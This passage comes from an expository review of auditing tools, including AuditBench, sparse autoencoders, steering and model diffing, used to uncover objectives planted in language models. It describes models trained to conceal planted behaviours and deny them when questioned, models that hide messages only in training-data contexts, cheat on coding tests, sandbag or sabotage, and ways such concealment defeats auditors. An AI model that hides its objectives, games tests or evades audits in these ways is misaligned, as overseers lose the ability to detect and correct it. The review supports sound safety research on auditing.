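Boyer adds that agents did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on all three of the target's training datasets (pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). The planted documents were in the pretraining data. An SAE that works mainly as an index to those documents would be less useful when the other two datasets dilute them.

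The rise from 13 to 42 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. According to Boyer, the combining agent started from ten reports. If each report had an independent 13 percent chance of containing the answer, the chance that at least one of the ten contained it would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

An agent that always recognised the right report would then succeed about three times in four. The combining agent succeeded 42 percent of the time, so it probably often had the right report available but chose another.

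These figures come from a single target model, and the researchers developed their agent on the same game they used to test it. They took steps against overfitting but still list this as a limitation. Comparing tools requires many targets, which AuditBench provides.

### Fifty-six targets and one small investigator

Each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours appears in four models. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in nearly every reply, while others appear only in certain situations. One makes the model hide messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is producing synthetic training data. Another makes it give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. All the main targets are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

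The four models for each behaviour combine the two ways of planting it (demonstration conversations or invented documents) with two ways of training against confession. To make the data for this training, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model try to extract confessions from another that was playing PRISM-4, and a third model rewrote the confessions into answers that revealed nothing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the target learns only from the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what the target should avoid.

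KTO produces the more secretive models. In their March 2026 post on the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that after KTO, confession rates on test prompts fell from about 51 percent to about 2 percent for the document-trained models and from about 9 percent to about 1 percent for the conversation-trained ones.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the target, and each test gives it at most one more tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten predictions, and another language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each tool's score is based on 896 runs, 16 per target, so differences of a point or two between tools could be chance.

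The ten predictions make the test lenient in one respect, since nine wrong guesses cost nothing. A real auditor would have to follow up all ten. The scorer is stricter about what counts as a match. *Distill to Detect* describes it as giving no credit for vague observations, so an agent that reports only that the model seems biased has failed. (*Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the agent to look for small planted preferences, such as one for owls or for Fanta.)

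None of the agents can see the training data, so AuditBench tests auditing with an SAE but without that data, a combination missing from the 2025 game.

### What the SAE tool shows the agent

The tool uses Goodfire's published SAE for the original Llama model, with Goodfire's labels. Sheshadri and colleagues run the target on 50 general investigative prompts and record the 50 most active features at layer 50 for each token. Even at 20 tokens per prompt, that would be 50,000 entries, far too many for an agent to read.

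Two filters shorten the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discards features about syntax and other low-level patterns. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme. The tool drops every token that scores below 0.4, on the assumption that unrelated features are probably noise. The researchers tried eleven cut-offs and found that lower ones let in too much noise and higher ones discarded too many tokens.

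The agent calls the tool with no arguments, so it cannot choose the text that is run through the SAE, whereas the fastest researcher in the 2025 game could. It gets the same list whatever it comes to suspect. Goodfire's labels may also mislead it, as a label based on public text would have done in the open replication of the game. AuditBench therefore tests a simple, fixed use of an SAE, and a skilled person could do more with one.

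The logit lens tool and the activation oracles work from fixed prompts in the same way. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations in plain language.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User's turn, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
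| The same three methods, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These figures are from the newest version of the paper. They differ somewhat from the earlier ones, in which chat alone was at about 37 percent, because Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the training data for the KTO models, retrained the models and reran every experiment.

SAE features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. The best tools used only text. In a scaffolded tool, a second copy of Haiku writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, optionally with a hint from the agent about what to explore, and the agent gets back all the answers. Without this help, agents typically tried having the target write the user's turn only five to ten times before going back to chatting. They also wasted prefills on openings the target would probably have produced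 anyway.

The overall averages hide a large difference between the ways of planting. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs after SFT and 82.6 percent after KTO. Since each of the four groups has 14 models, its average on the conversation-trained models must have been about

$$\frac{4 \times 58.0 - 86.6 - 82.6}{2} = 31.4$$

percent, which is roughly what chat alone achieves. The method's advantage comes almost entirely from the document-trained models, which tend to imitate those documents when they continue plain text. An auditor who meets a model with no such documents in its past should expect much less from text completion.

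White-box tools also did best on document-trained models with SFT. On average, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, so their individual gains sum to about 33 points. The SAE and the logit lens added little, and honesty steering lowered the success rate, so the activation oracles and the remaining steering tool must have added roughly 17 points each.

Sheshadri and colleagues built that steering tool from only a handful of prefilled openings that invite a confession. They paired each with a bland opening such as "I'd be happy to help with that" and averaged the differences in activation. Adding this average difference to the target's activations as it runs pushes it towards the answers it would give if the auditor had prefilled one of the confessional openings. For each message, the agent sees the normal answer and the steered one side by side. So even among tools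 that need the model's activations, a difference in means from a few examples helped more than an SAE with tens of thousands of features.

The advantage of white-box tools disappeared on conversation-trained models, where the success rate was about 34 percent with or without them. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these, the gains from scaffolded prompting also largely disappeared, and the agent did worse with many tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows whether an unintended objective in a commercial model would behave more like these models or the easy ones. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

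### The model that disliked regulation

The strongest evidence for the SAE comes from a planted behaviour in which the target expresses scepticism about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that only chats with the target rarely raises the subject. In the newest version of the paper, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool.

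The SAE helped the agent find a subject to investigate. Some of the features active on the general prompts were about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. An agent that saw them asked the target about AI policy until the bias showed. This is discovery in the sense Peng and colleagues defend, because nobody had told the agent which concept to look for.

But three other tools did better, finding the behaviour in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs. In an earlier version of the paper, the tools that did better included scaffolded sampling of the user's turn, a text-only method that succeeded in all 16 runs. So even in the example the benchmark uses to showcase SAEs, an auditor could have done better without one.

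The same earlier version reported 0 successes for chat alone and 3 for the SAE. Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so the change from 3 to 8 could be chance. A tool that truly succeeded one time in three would get three or fewer successes in about 17 percent of such sets, and eight or more in about 13 percent. The case shows that an SAE can help here, but the exact rate deserves little weight.

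The anti-regulation behaviour was also one of the six that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools. They chose the SAE's cut-off of 0.4 and the steering vectors' strengths by trying different values on 12 models with these behaviours. Tools tend to look somewhat better on the cases they were tuned on. All 12 models were trained with SFT and none with KTO, which may also partly explain why the tuned tools transferred so poorly to the KTO models.

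A fixed list of activations can also miss a behaviour that only certain users trigger. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers acts normally with everyone else. In the earlier version of the paper, chat rarely exposed this behaviour and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded sampling of the user's turn, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and all 16 on the conversation-trained one. When asked to write a user's message, the target often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the target treated people from different companies. The white-box tools probably failed because general questions about the model's goals give it no reason to represent an Anthropic employee.

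### Evidence that the agent fails to use

Running the full agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without it. In one test, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses. In another, a judge who already knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The judge must say no if the output is generic or if an auditor scanning many outputs would overlook it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap".

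The clearest example is a model that cheats on programming problems. When a problem has no solution, the model writes code that returns the expected answers for the known test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool found relevant features, such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't give the model an impossible problem.

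To get from the feature to the behaviour, an agent has to guess that a feature about formats matters, ask what a model might do wrong with test cases, and then think of a problem that cannot be solved honestly. A judge who knows the answer needs none of these steps, so testing whether a tool's output "contains" the answer overstates how useful the tool is to someone who doesn't know the answer. The agents of Bricken and colleagues, which had no SAE for that part of the study, struggled with the same kind of behaviour. They failed to notice hard-coded test cases and research sandbagging, which a commenter on the researchers' post said were among the more dangerous behaviours in the set.

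Other tools misled agents. Honesty steering adds a direction computed from honest and deceptive answers, and the steered answers often included confessions to faults the targets did not have. Agents noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent their time on false leads. This explains how a tool that agents are free to ignore can lower their success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

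Petri, an open-source auditing agent that Anthropic released in October 2025, had a similar effect. It turns short scenario descriptions, called seeds, into long conversations with the target, which a judge model then scores. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 default seeds three times on each target, with conversations of up to 15 turns, and kept the 50 transcripts that the judge rated most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read a summary of each transcript and open any that looked interesting.

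In 41 of 64 runs with these transcripts, the agent detected the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. Such deference tends to emerge over several turns, and Petri is strong in multi-turn conversations. But the agent did worse at finding the model that withholds information to protect animals, succeeding in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. It seems to have relied on Petri's findings and stopped exploring by itself. Petri's default seeds mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage, so they were a poor match for behaviours like these. An auditor who wrote seeds for a wider range of faults might get more out of Petri, and would need only text access.

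### What a better agent or a better tool might change

Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator would presumably call its tools more often, write its own varied prompts and see that a feature about test formats is a reason to try an impossible problem. That last skill would favour the SAE, whose evidence is usually indirect and takes some imagination to use. But better prompts and guesses would also help an agent that only chats, and the tools that return the target's own words already supply evidence that needs less interpretation. So it isn't obvious that a stronger investigator would narrow the gap between SAEs and the cheap baselines.

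On the hardest targets, Sheshadri and colleagues attributed part of the agent's failure to the tools, which gave it little evidence and distracted it.

Honesty steering went from the worst tool in the benchmark to one of the best in a few months, at least on the easier targets. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the original honesty vector with one computed from a new set of contrasting examples, and adjusted the steering strength according to how far the activations already point in the vector's direction. On the document-trained models, an agent with the new tool found the behaviour in 83 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 35 to 39 percent with the original vector and 42 to 44 percent without steering. The new score is about as good as that of scaffolded text completion.

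AuditBench's result for SAEs therefore applies only to the SAE tool it tested, which a redesign might also improve a great deal. An obvious change would be to let the agent choose the text. Even so, the steering result supports the case for baselines, since the improved steering tool uses a direction taken from labelled contrasts and no SAE.

Natural language autoencoders have done well on the older game. They describe an activation in ordinary sentences, whereas an SAE gives a list of numbered features. In a 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from Anthropic, agents used them to audit the model that tries to please reward models. These agents found the root cause more effectively than the baselines and could succeed without the training data, which was not used to train the autoencoder either. The 2025 game left open whether a white-box tool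 could do this, so the result is some of the best evidence that reading activations can help an auditor who has no documents to search.

There is less evidence for these autoencoders on AuditBench itself. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a 2026 forum post, tried them on the Llama targets, but only in the tests without an agent. Its author could not feed in every token's description, so chose a sample based on how badly the autoencoder had reconstructed the activations. Given the gap between such tests and full audits, good results there would not show that an agent could use the tool.

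### Clean models, narrow training and an accidental flaw

Every AuditBench target has something wrong with it, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would flag a harmless model. False alarms were the main problem in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a small test of Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, though, so in that respect the task was easier than AuditBench.

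AuditBench's targets are also narrow fine-tunes, in which brief extra training adds one explicit behaviour. This changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. The main results come from one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions built on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller open model, but did not repeat the tool comparison on them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures tools in the same way, cautions that nobody yet knows whether a tool's gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

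The benchmark did produce one such behaviour by accident. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for faults that nobody had planted. In 20.3 percent of the transcripts, the target finished its answer and then invented the user's next message. All but 5 of these 2,240 cases came from KTO models. The cause was the fault in the training data, where an average of 11.2 percent of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. In the worst-affected model, 66.3 percent of replies to a set of test prompts contained an invented message. After retraining, the figure was 0.6 percent, and those few cases were false alarms.

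A model caught this unplanned fault just by reading ordinary text, and the researchers then traced it to its source by checking the data. The same scan flagged other odd behaviours, but these appeared in fewer than 1 percent of about 17,000 further samples, so they may have been flukes. The invented messages were easy to notice, and the target did not try to hide them. An unintended objective might be harder to spot, and a model might conceal it.

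## Comparing the audited model with the model it was made from

An auditor who has both the target model and the model it was made from can study the change between them, which is much smaller than the model itself. Researchers call this model diffing. It suits AuditBench's main targets well because Meta has published the Llama model they were made from. Any difference between a target and that original is the planted behaviour, the training against confession, or a side effect of one of them.

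Most diffing methods require the weights of both models, though a few need only their answers. A developer has the earlier versions of its own models, but an outsider has the original only if the developer published it. The closest published model may be a poor match for an assistant, since it may be the raw pretrained model, which differs from the assistant in many intended ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that tools generally did better with a reference model, but cautioned that many frontier models have no natural reference.

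### Reading both models' answers

The simplest way to compare the two models is to give them the same prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers to 1,000 real user requests from each of three pairs of models, then compared two ways of analysing the answers.

In the first method, a language model describes how the two answers to each prompt differ. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as that one model gives more dangerous advice. In the second, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets become the hypotheses. This SAE never processes the activations of the models being compared, so the experiment tests SAEs as a way of analysing text.

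A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis picks the right model. For one model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate, but the behaviour appeared in only 3.4 percent of pairs, or about 17 in 500. An auditor reading a few dozen answers could easily have missed it.

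The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate, frequent and interesting, but the language model's were more abstract. When a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Each method also found things the other missed. Only the language model reported that the risky adviser's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and the SAE method described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly.

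Neither method found the secret of a model that assumes its user is a woman. Both reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues found afterwards that the model never stated its assumption on these prompts, so its answers contained very little evidence of the secret. Prefilling had revealed the same kind of secret to an auditor that knew to ask about gender. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a similar failure, in which agents found real differences between a model and its original but not the planted secret. The paper attributes this to a badly made target model.

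### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

The planted subject may show up inside the model even when it never reaches the answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each target and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

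$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(t_n) - h^{\mathrm{orig}}_j(t_n)\right)$$

Here $h_j(t_n)$ is the activation at position $j$ of passage $t_n$, in the fine-tuned model or the original. The method takes the difference in means between the two models' activations instead of between those of two sets of labelled examples, so the auditor needs no labels and doesn't have to know what to look for.

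Researchers read the difference between the two models' activations in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, so the model outputs words that the difference resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary" and "masterful". The second method adds the difference to the audited model's activations while it answers everyday requests. With the difference added, a model that had learned to love cats began writing about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

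An investigator agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 received these words and the steered answers, and could also send both models a limited number of prompts. A grader scored the agent's description of the planted objective from 1 to 5. The 33 targets were built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
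| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the models trained on invented documents, a grade of 2 requires only the general topic, such as cake baking. Higher grades require specific false facts, such as a recommended oven temperature of 450 degrees. The 91 percent therefore mostly reflects success at finding the topic, and an auditor still has to find out what the model does with it.

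The baseline was also fairly weak, because the agent could only chat. Twenty of the 33 targets were trained on invented documents, and on AuditBench's targets of that kind, scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80 percent of the time without access to activations. So the experiment shows that subtraction beats simple questioning, but it doesn't test whether subtraction beats better questioning methods.

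An even simpler method, which may work better, is to subtract only the two models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. At each position in some ordinary text, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages, which is only 30,000 positions.

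They tried this on the open replication of the 2025 auditing-game model, including its secrecy training. The most frequent tokens were versions of "AI", followed by "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and "decimal". Together, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 invented errors. They also included "population", which belongs to one of the habits found with SAE feature 30277 in the same model. On Spanish text, the method produced colour words, which match an error about Spanish answers that the researchers had held out of training.

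Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of errors they already had. A blind auditor would have to infer from "aluminum", "iron" and "atomic" that the model puts atomic numbers after the names of elements. But those words suggest obvious questions to ask the model, and the method requires neither an SAE nor the training data.

### Keeping the main direction of the weight change

An auditor with both sets of weights can also edit the change itself. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, use singular value decomposition (SVD). It splits the difference between two weight matrices into simple pieces, ordered by size:

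$$W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{orig}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and adds to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. SVD rank truncation keeps only the first piece of every matrix. The auditor then questions the truncated model.

The forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains why this might work. In AuditBench's targets, the first piece is usually far larger than the others. A common measure of this is the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th piece. Invented strengths of 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of $110/100 = 1.1$, which means the change acts almost entirely in one direction. The post's hypothesis is that the largest piece carries the planted behaviour and the smaller ones carry the training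 against confession, so truncation would leave a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides it. The post notes that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect this.

The researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting a confession, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses at the planted objective. It succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of the document-trained models and 18 to 38 percent of the conversation-trained ones. Before truncation, the worst behavior admitted by the target that praises Anthropic's researchers was hedging too much. Afterwards, it described being overly agreeable with people who claim certain affiliations.

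Truncation can at best undo the secrecy training. This gains little for the conversation-trained models, which rarely confessed even before that training, perhaps because no document had described their habit to them. The percentages are also hard to compare with AuditBench's, because AuditBench used a smaller investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The method did much worse on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which has many habits instead of one. With one piece per matrix, the agent identified none of the 52 errors. With three pieces, it identified three errors and began to suspect reward models. Truncation suits AuditBench's targets for another reason. Their makers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that confines each weight change to a few directions.

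The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between two models' logits so that words the target would almost never write appear in the output. It matched truncation and also worked with a safety-prompted reference in place of the original model, so it is one of the few diffing methods that could suit an auditor who has only the finished model.

### Sparse dictionaries for two models

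A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. It turns both models' activations on the same token into a single list of features, then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own decoder. Feature $i$ therefore has two directions, $d_i^{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$, and their lengths show which model uses it:

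$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\mathrm{orig}}\|}{\|d_i^{\mathrm{orig}}\| + \|d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, so an auditor would read those features first.

Crosscoders can miss a planted objective because their training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the objective changes the activations only slightly and on few tokens. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), the few features allowed to be active on each token therefore nearly always represent concepts the two models share. The paper adds a loss term that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the models' activations, and prevents the shared features from helping to reconstruct that difference.

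The new version found features that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten targets. It beat earlier methods based on SAEs but only matched the activation subtraction of Minder and colleagues at finding an unknown objective. It used about 200 million tokens of training text for each pair of models, while Diff Mining needs 30,000 positions. The extra computing gives the auditor separate features to turn up and down, and turning them down partly suppressed the behaviour.

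### The case for a reference atlas

The best recent argument for sparse features comes from a method that does not need the original model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, July 2026) proposes training one large dictionary on several well-studied models and reusing it for every new target. The auditor fits a linear map that reconstructs the target's activations from the dictionary's features, then trains a small SAE on the reconstruction error. The map accounts for ordinary concepts, which leaves the small SAE free to represent what is specific to the target.

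Three objectives were planted in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy and bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six test runs. By comparison, on Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. Suppressing the leading features during generation removed the planted behaviour, which had appeared in every answer, and unrelated answers still showed no sign of it.

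This is a clear win over other sparse dictionaries, but the test gives the auditor a lot of help. Wu and Che rank features by how much more active they are on transcripts that show the planted behaviour than on transcripts that do not. An auditor with those transcripts could notice the model repeatedly recommending one brand of mousse by reading them. A difference in means on the same transcripts would be a natural baseline, but the comparison covers only sparse dictionaries. An auditor prepared to read 20 features would also reach those ranked 9 and 12.

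The other result is harder to dismiss, because nobody planted the behaviour. In the unmodified Qwen model, the leftover features included a group about emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing this group lowered the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 percent and left 100 unrelated answers essentially unchanged. But the researchers had chosen politics as the subject. The result also depends on the four reference models, all trained by Western developers, since any habit they share with the target would look normal.

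### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

Minder and colleagues presented their success mainly as a warning about planted objectives. The documents used to plant an objective all concern the same subject, so a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time, even when it processes unrelated web text. The subtraction picks up this constant bias. When the researchers replaced the part of the target's activations along the bias with the original's, the target got worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of three models it also got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias were a form of overfitting.

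An assistant's real training covers thousands of subjects, so it may leave no such bias. The same method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. The researchers also subtracted the raw pretrained model from the target, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent still did about as well, so the narrow training had left a much stronger trace than the chat training.

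They then diluted the planted documents with ordinary text. Adding one part of ordinary text to ten parts of documents significantly weakened the traces, and at equal parts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In some models, dilution also weakened the false beliefs. Kocher and colleagues found that logit differences gave more relevant words and better agent scores than activation differences at every ratio they tried, up to two parts of ordinary text to one of documents.

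*The Model Organism Lottery* is the most thorough test of the objection. Its researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, so differences in how easily tools found the habit came from how it was planted. For the realistic version, they reproduced part of the original training of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and worked the habit into that data. This often made habits harder to read. Mixing in unrelated data did so less reliably. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

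Habits were hardest to detect when they were copied from one model to another. When a fresh model was trained on the ordinary answers of a model with a planted habit, activation oracles identified the habit 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for models trained directly. The fresh model had never seen the odd documents or staged examples that planted the habit. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging a planted model's weights with the original model's as another way to make the planted model more natural. They warn that carelessly mixing in chat data can make the model worse at conversation.

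If planted objectives are too easy to find, the results of the simple diffing methods are the most in doubt, because subtraction and truncation both rely on a concentrated change. There is no sign yet that SAEs cope better with a diffuse change. *Lottery* also tried SAEs, but got so little valid signal that it left them out of the main results. Choosing better text might help any of these tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning shifted activations three to five times more on prompts about the planted subject than on neutral ones, but an auditor who does not know the subject cannot choose those prompts.

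The *Lottery* models had only about a billion parameters, and their habits were harmless, such as favouring Italian food. The realistic version also changed just one late stage of training, and the researchers expect habits learned earlier to be even harder to find.

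## What SAE features show that simpler readings of activations miss

The comparisons so far have assumed that an SAE feature stands for something the audited model represents. A feature could instead be an artefact of SAE training. Its example texts might still look coherent, and the auditor would then investigate something unrelated to the model. Two studies from 2026 found the usual evidence for SAE features weaker than the field had assumed.

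### Random features that look meaningful

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 directions from a dictionary of 3,200. They gave four standard kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which are also unknown for real models.

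In the more realistic version of the test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, in the same range as the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The best was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features for each token. It recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a problem for auditors, because an objective that affects only a few conversations is likely to involve rare features.

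The researchers then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three versions with a part that could not learn freely. In one, the decoder directions $d_i$ stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move a little but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the last, the encoder weights $w_i$, which determine the texts that activate a feature, stayed random. These are the scores for one SAE design on Gemma:

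| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder nearly random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature (chance is 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing feature values can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label features and predict from each label which texts would activate the feature. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on this test, and the trained ones scored 0.90.

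If a partly random SAE scores as well as a trained one, a high score is no evidence that the features are real. An SAE with 73,728 features will contain some that match almost any concept by chance. For example, one feature from the partly random SAEs was labeled as representing words that express kindness and positive traits, which an auditor looking for flattery could mistake for evidence of it.

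However, the tie doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. No single random version matches the trained SAE in every row of the table, and the headline comparison takes the best random score for each measure. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. "Random" is also a generous word for the version that ties on causal editing. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to become

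$$d_i = 0.8\, r_i + 0.6\, u_i$$

where $r_i$ is the random starting direction and $u_i$ is any direction at right angles to it, so training can still choose a sizeable part of the result. The encoder was also free to learn in both versions with a restricted decoder, and the labelling test depends only on which texts activate a feature. When the encoder itself was random, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on that test.

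Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They did not test their random SAEs in an audit. That would be a useful control, because if an investigator agent did equally well with a random SAE, its leads would not be coming from the learned features.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and found two clearly faulty. Both switch off chosen features and measure the effect on probes, and at some settings an SAE scored lower on both the longer it trained. On one of them, a perfect SAE, built from the known features of an artificial model, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones.

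The most reliable test used the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, so the negative results on probing come from the best measure available. But even this test was poor at separating variants of one SAE design. Chanin estimates that a single run of the older probing test, with one feature, can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.035, and the gap between the trained SAE and the best random version was 0.03. The tie may therefore be partly due to an imprecise test, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs.

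Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30 percent of their features. An auditor who trained a second SAE would get a largely different set of features to investigate.

### Concepts that nobody asked for

An auditor can tolerate unreliable leads if they are easy to check, and Peng and colleagues make this part of their case for SAEs as discovery tools. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can mark the texts for that concept directly, without using the activations, and they will find out if the feature's label was wrong. An unreliable feature does direct harm in detection and steering because those tasks use the feature itself.

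Their main example comes from a study led by Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors, on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, kept the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. They compared these hypotheses with those from simpler methods: asking a language model directly, sorting the headlines by topic, counting short phrases, and using the entries of the embeddings without an SAE. The SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found them more helpful.

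This is a fair test against simple baselines, and the SAE did better. However, the method needs an outcome to predict, such as the number of clicks on each headline, and an auditor has no such number for a hidden objective. The nearest substitute is a label for which of two models wrote an answer. With such labels, Kempf and colleagues found that a language model reading the answers did about as well as an SAE.

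Another example from Peng and colleagues is closer to what an auditor needs. Movva and colleagues used SAE features to find what human raters reward in the data companies use to train assistants. They found that toxic answers often won and answers stressing environmental sustainability tended to lose. An auditor with access to such data could find a scoring error before any model learned to exploit it. Peng and colleagues don't report whether a language model reading the same data would have found the same patterns.

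Checking also only removes false leads. If an SAE has no feature for the relevant concept, the auditor gets no lead to check, and the artificial test suggests this happens often with rare concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their division between known and unknown concepts will seem too strong to some researchers.

### Asking a second model about an activation

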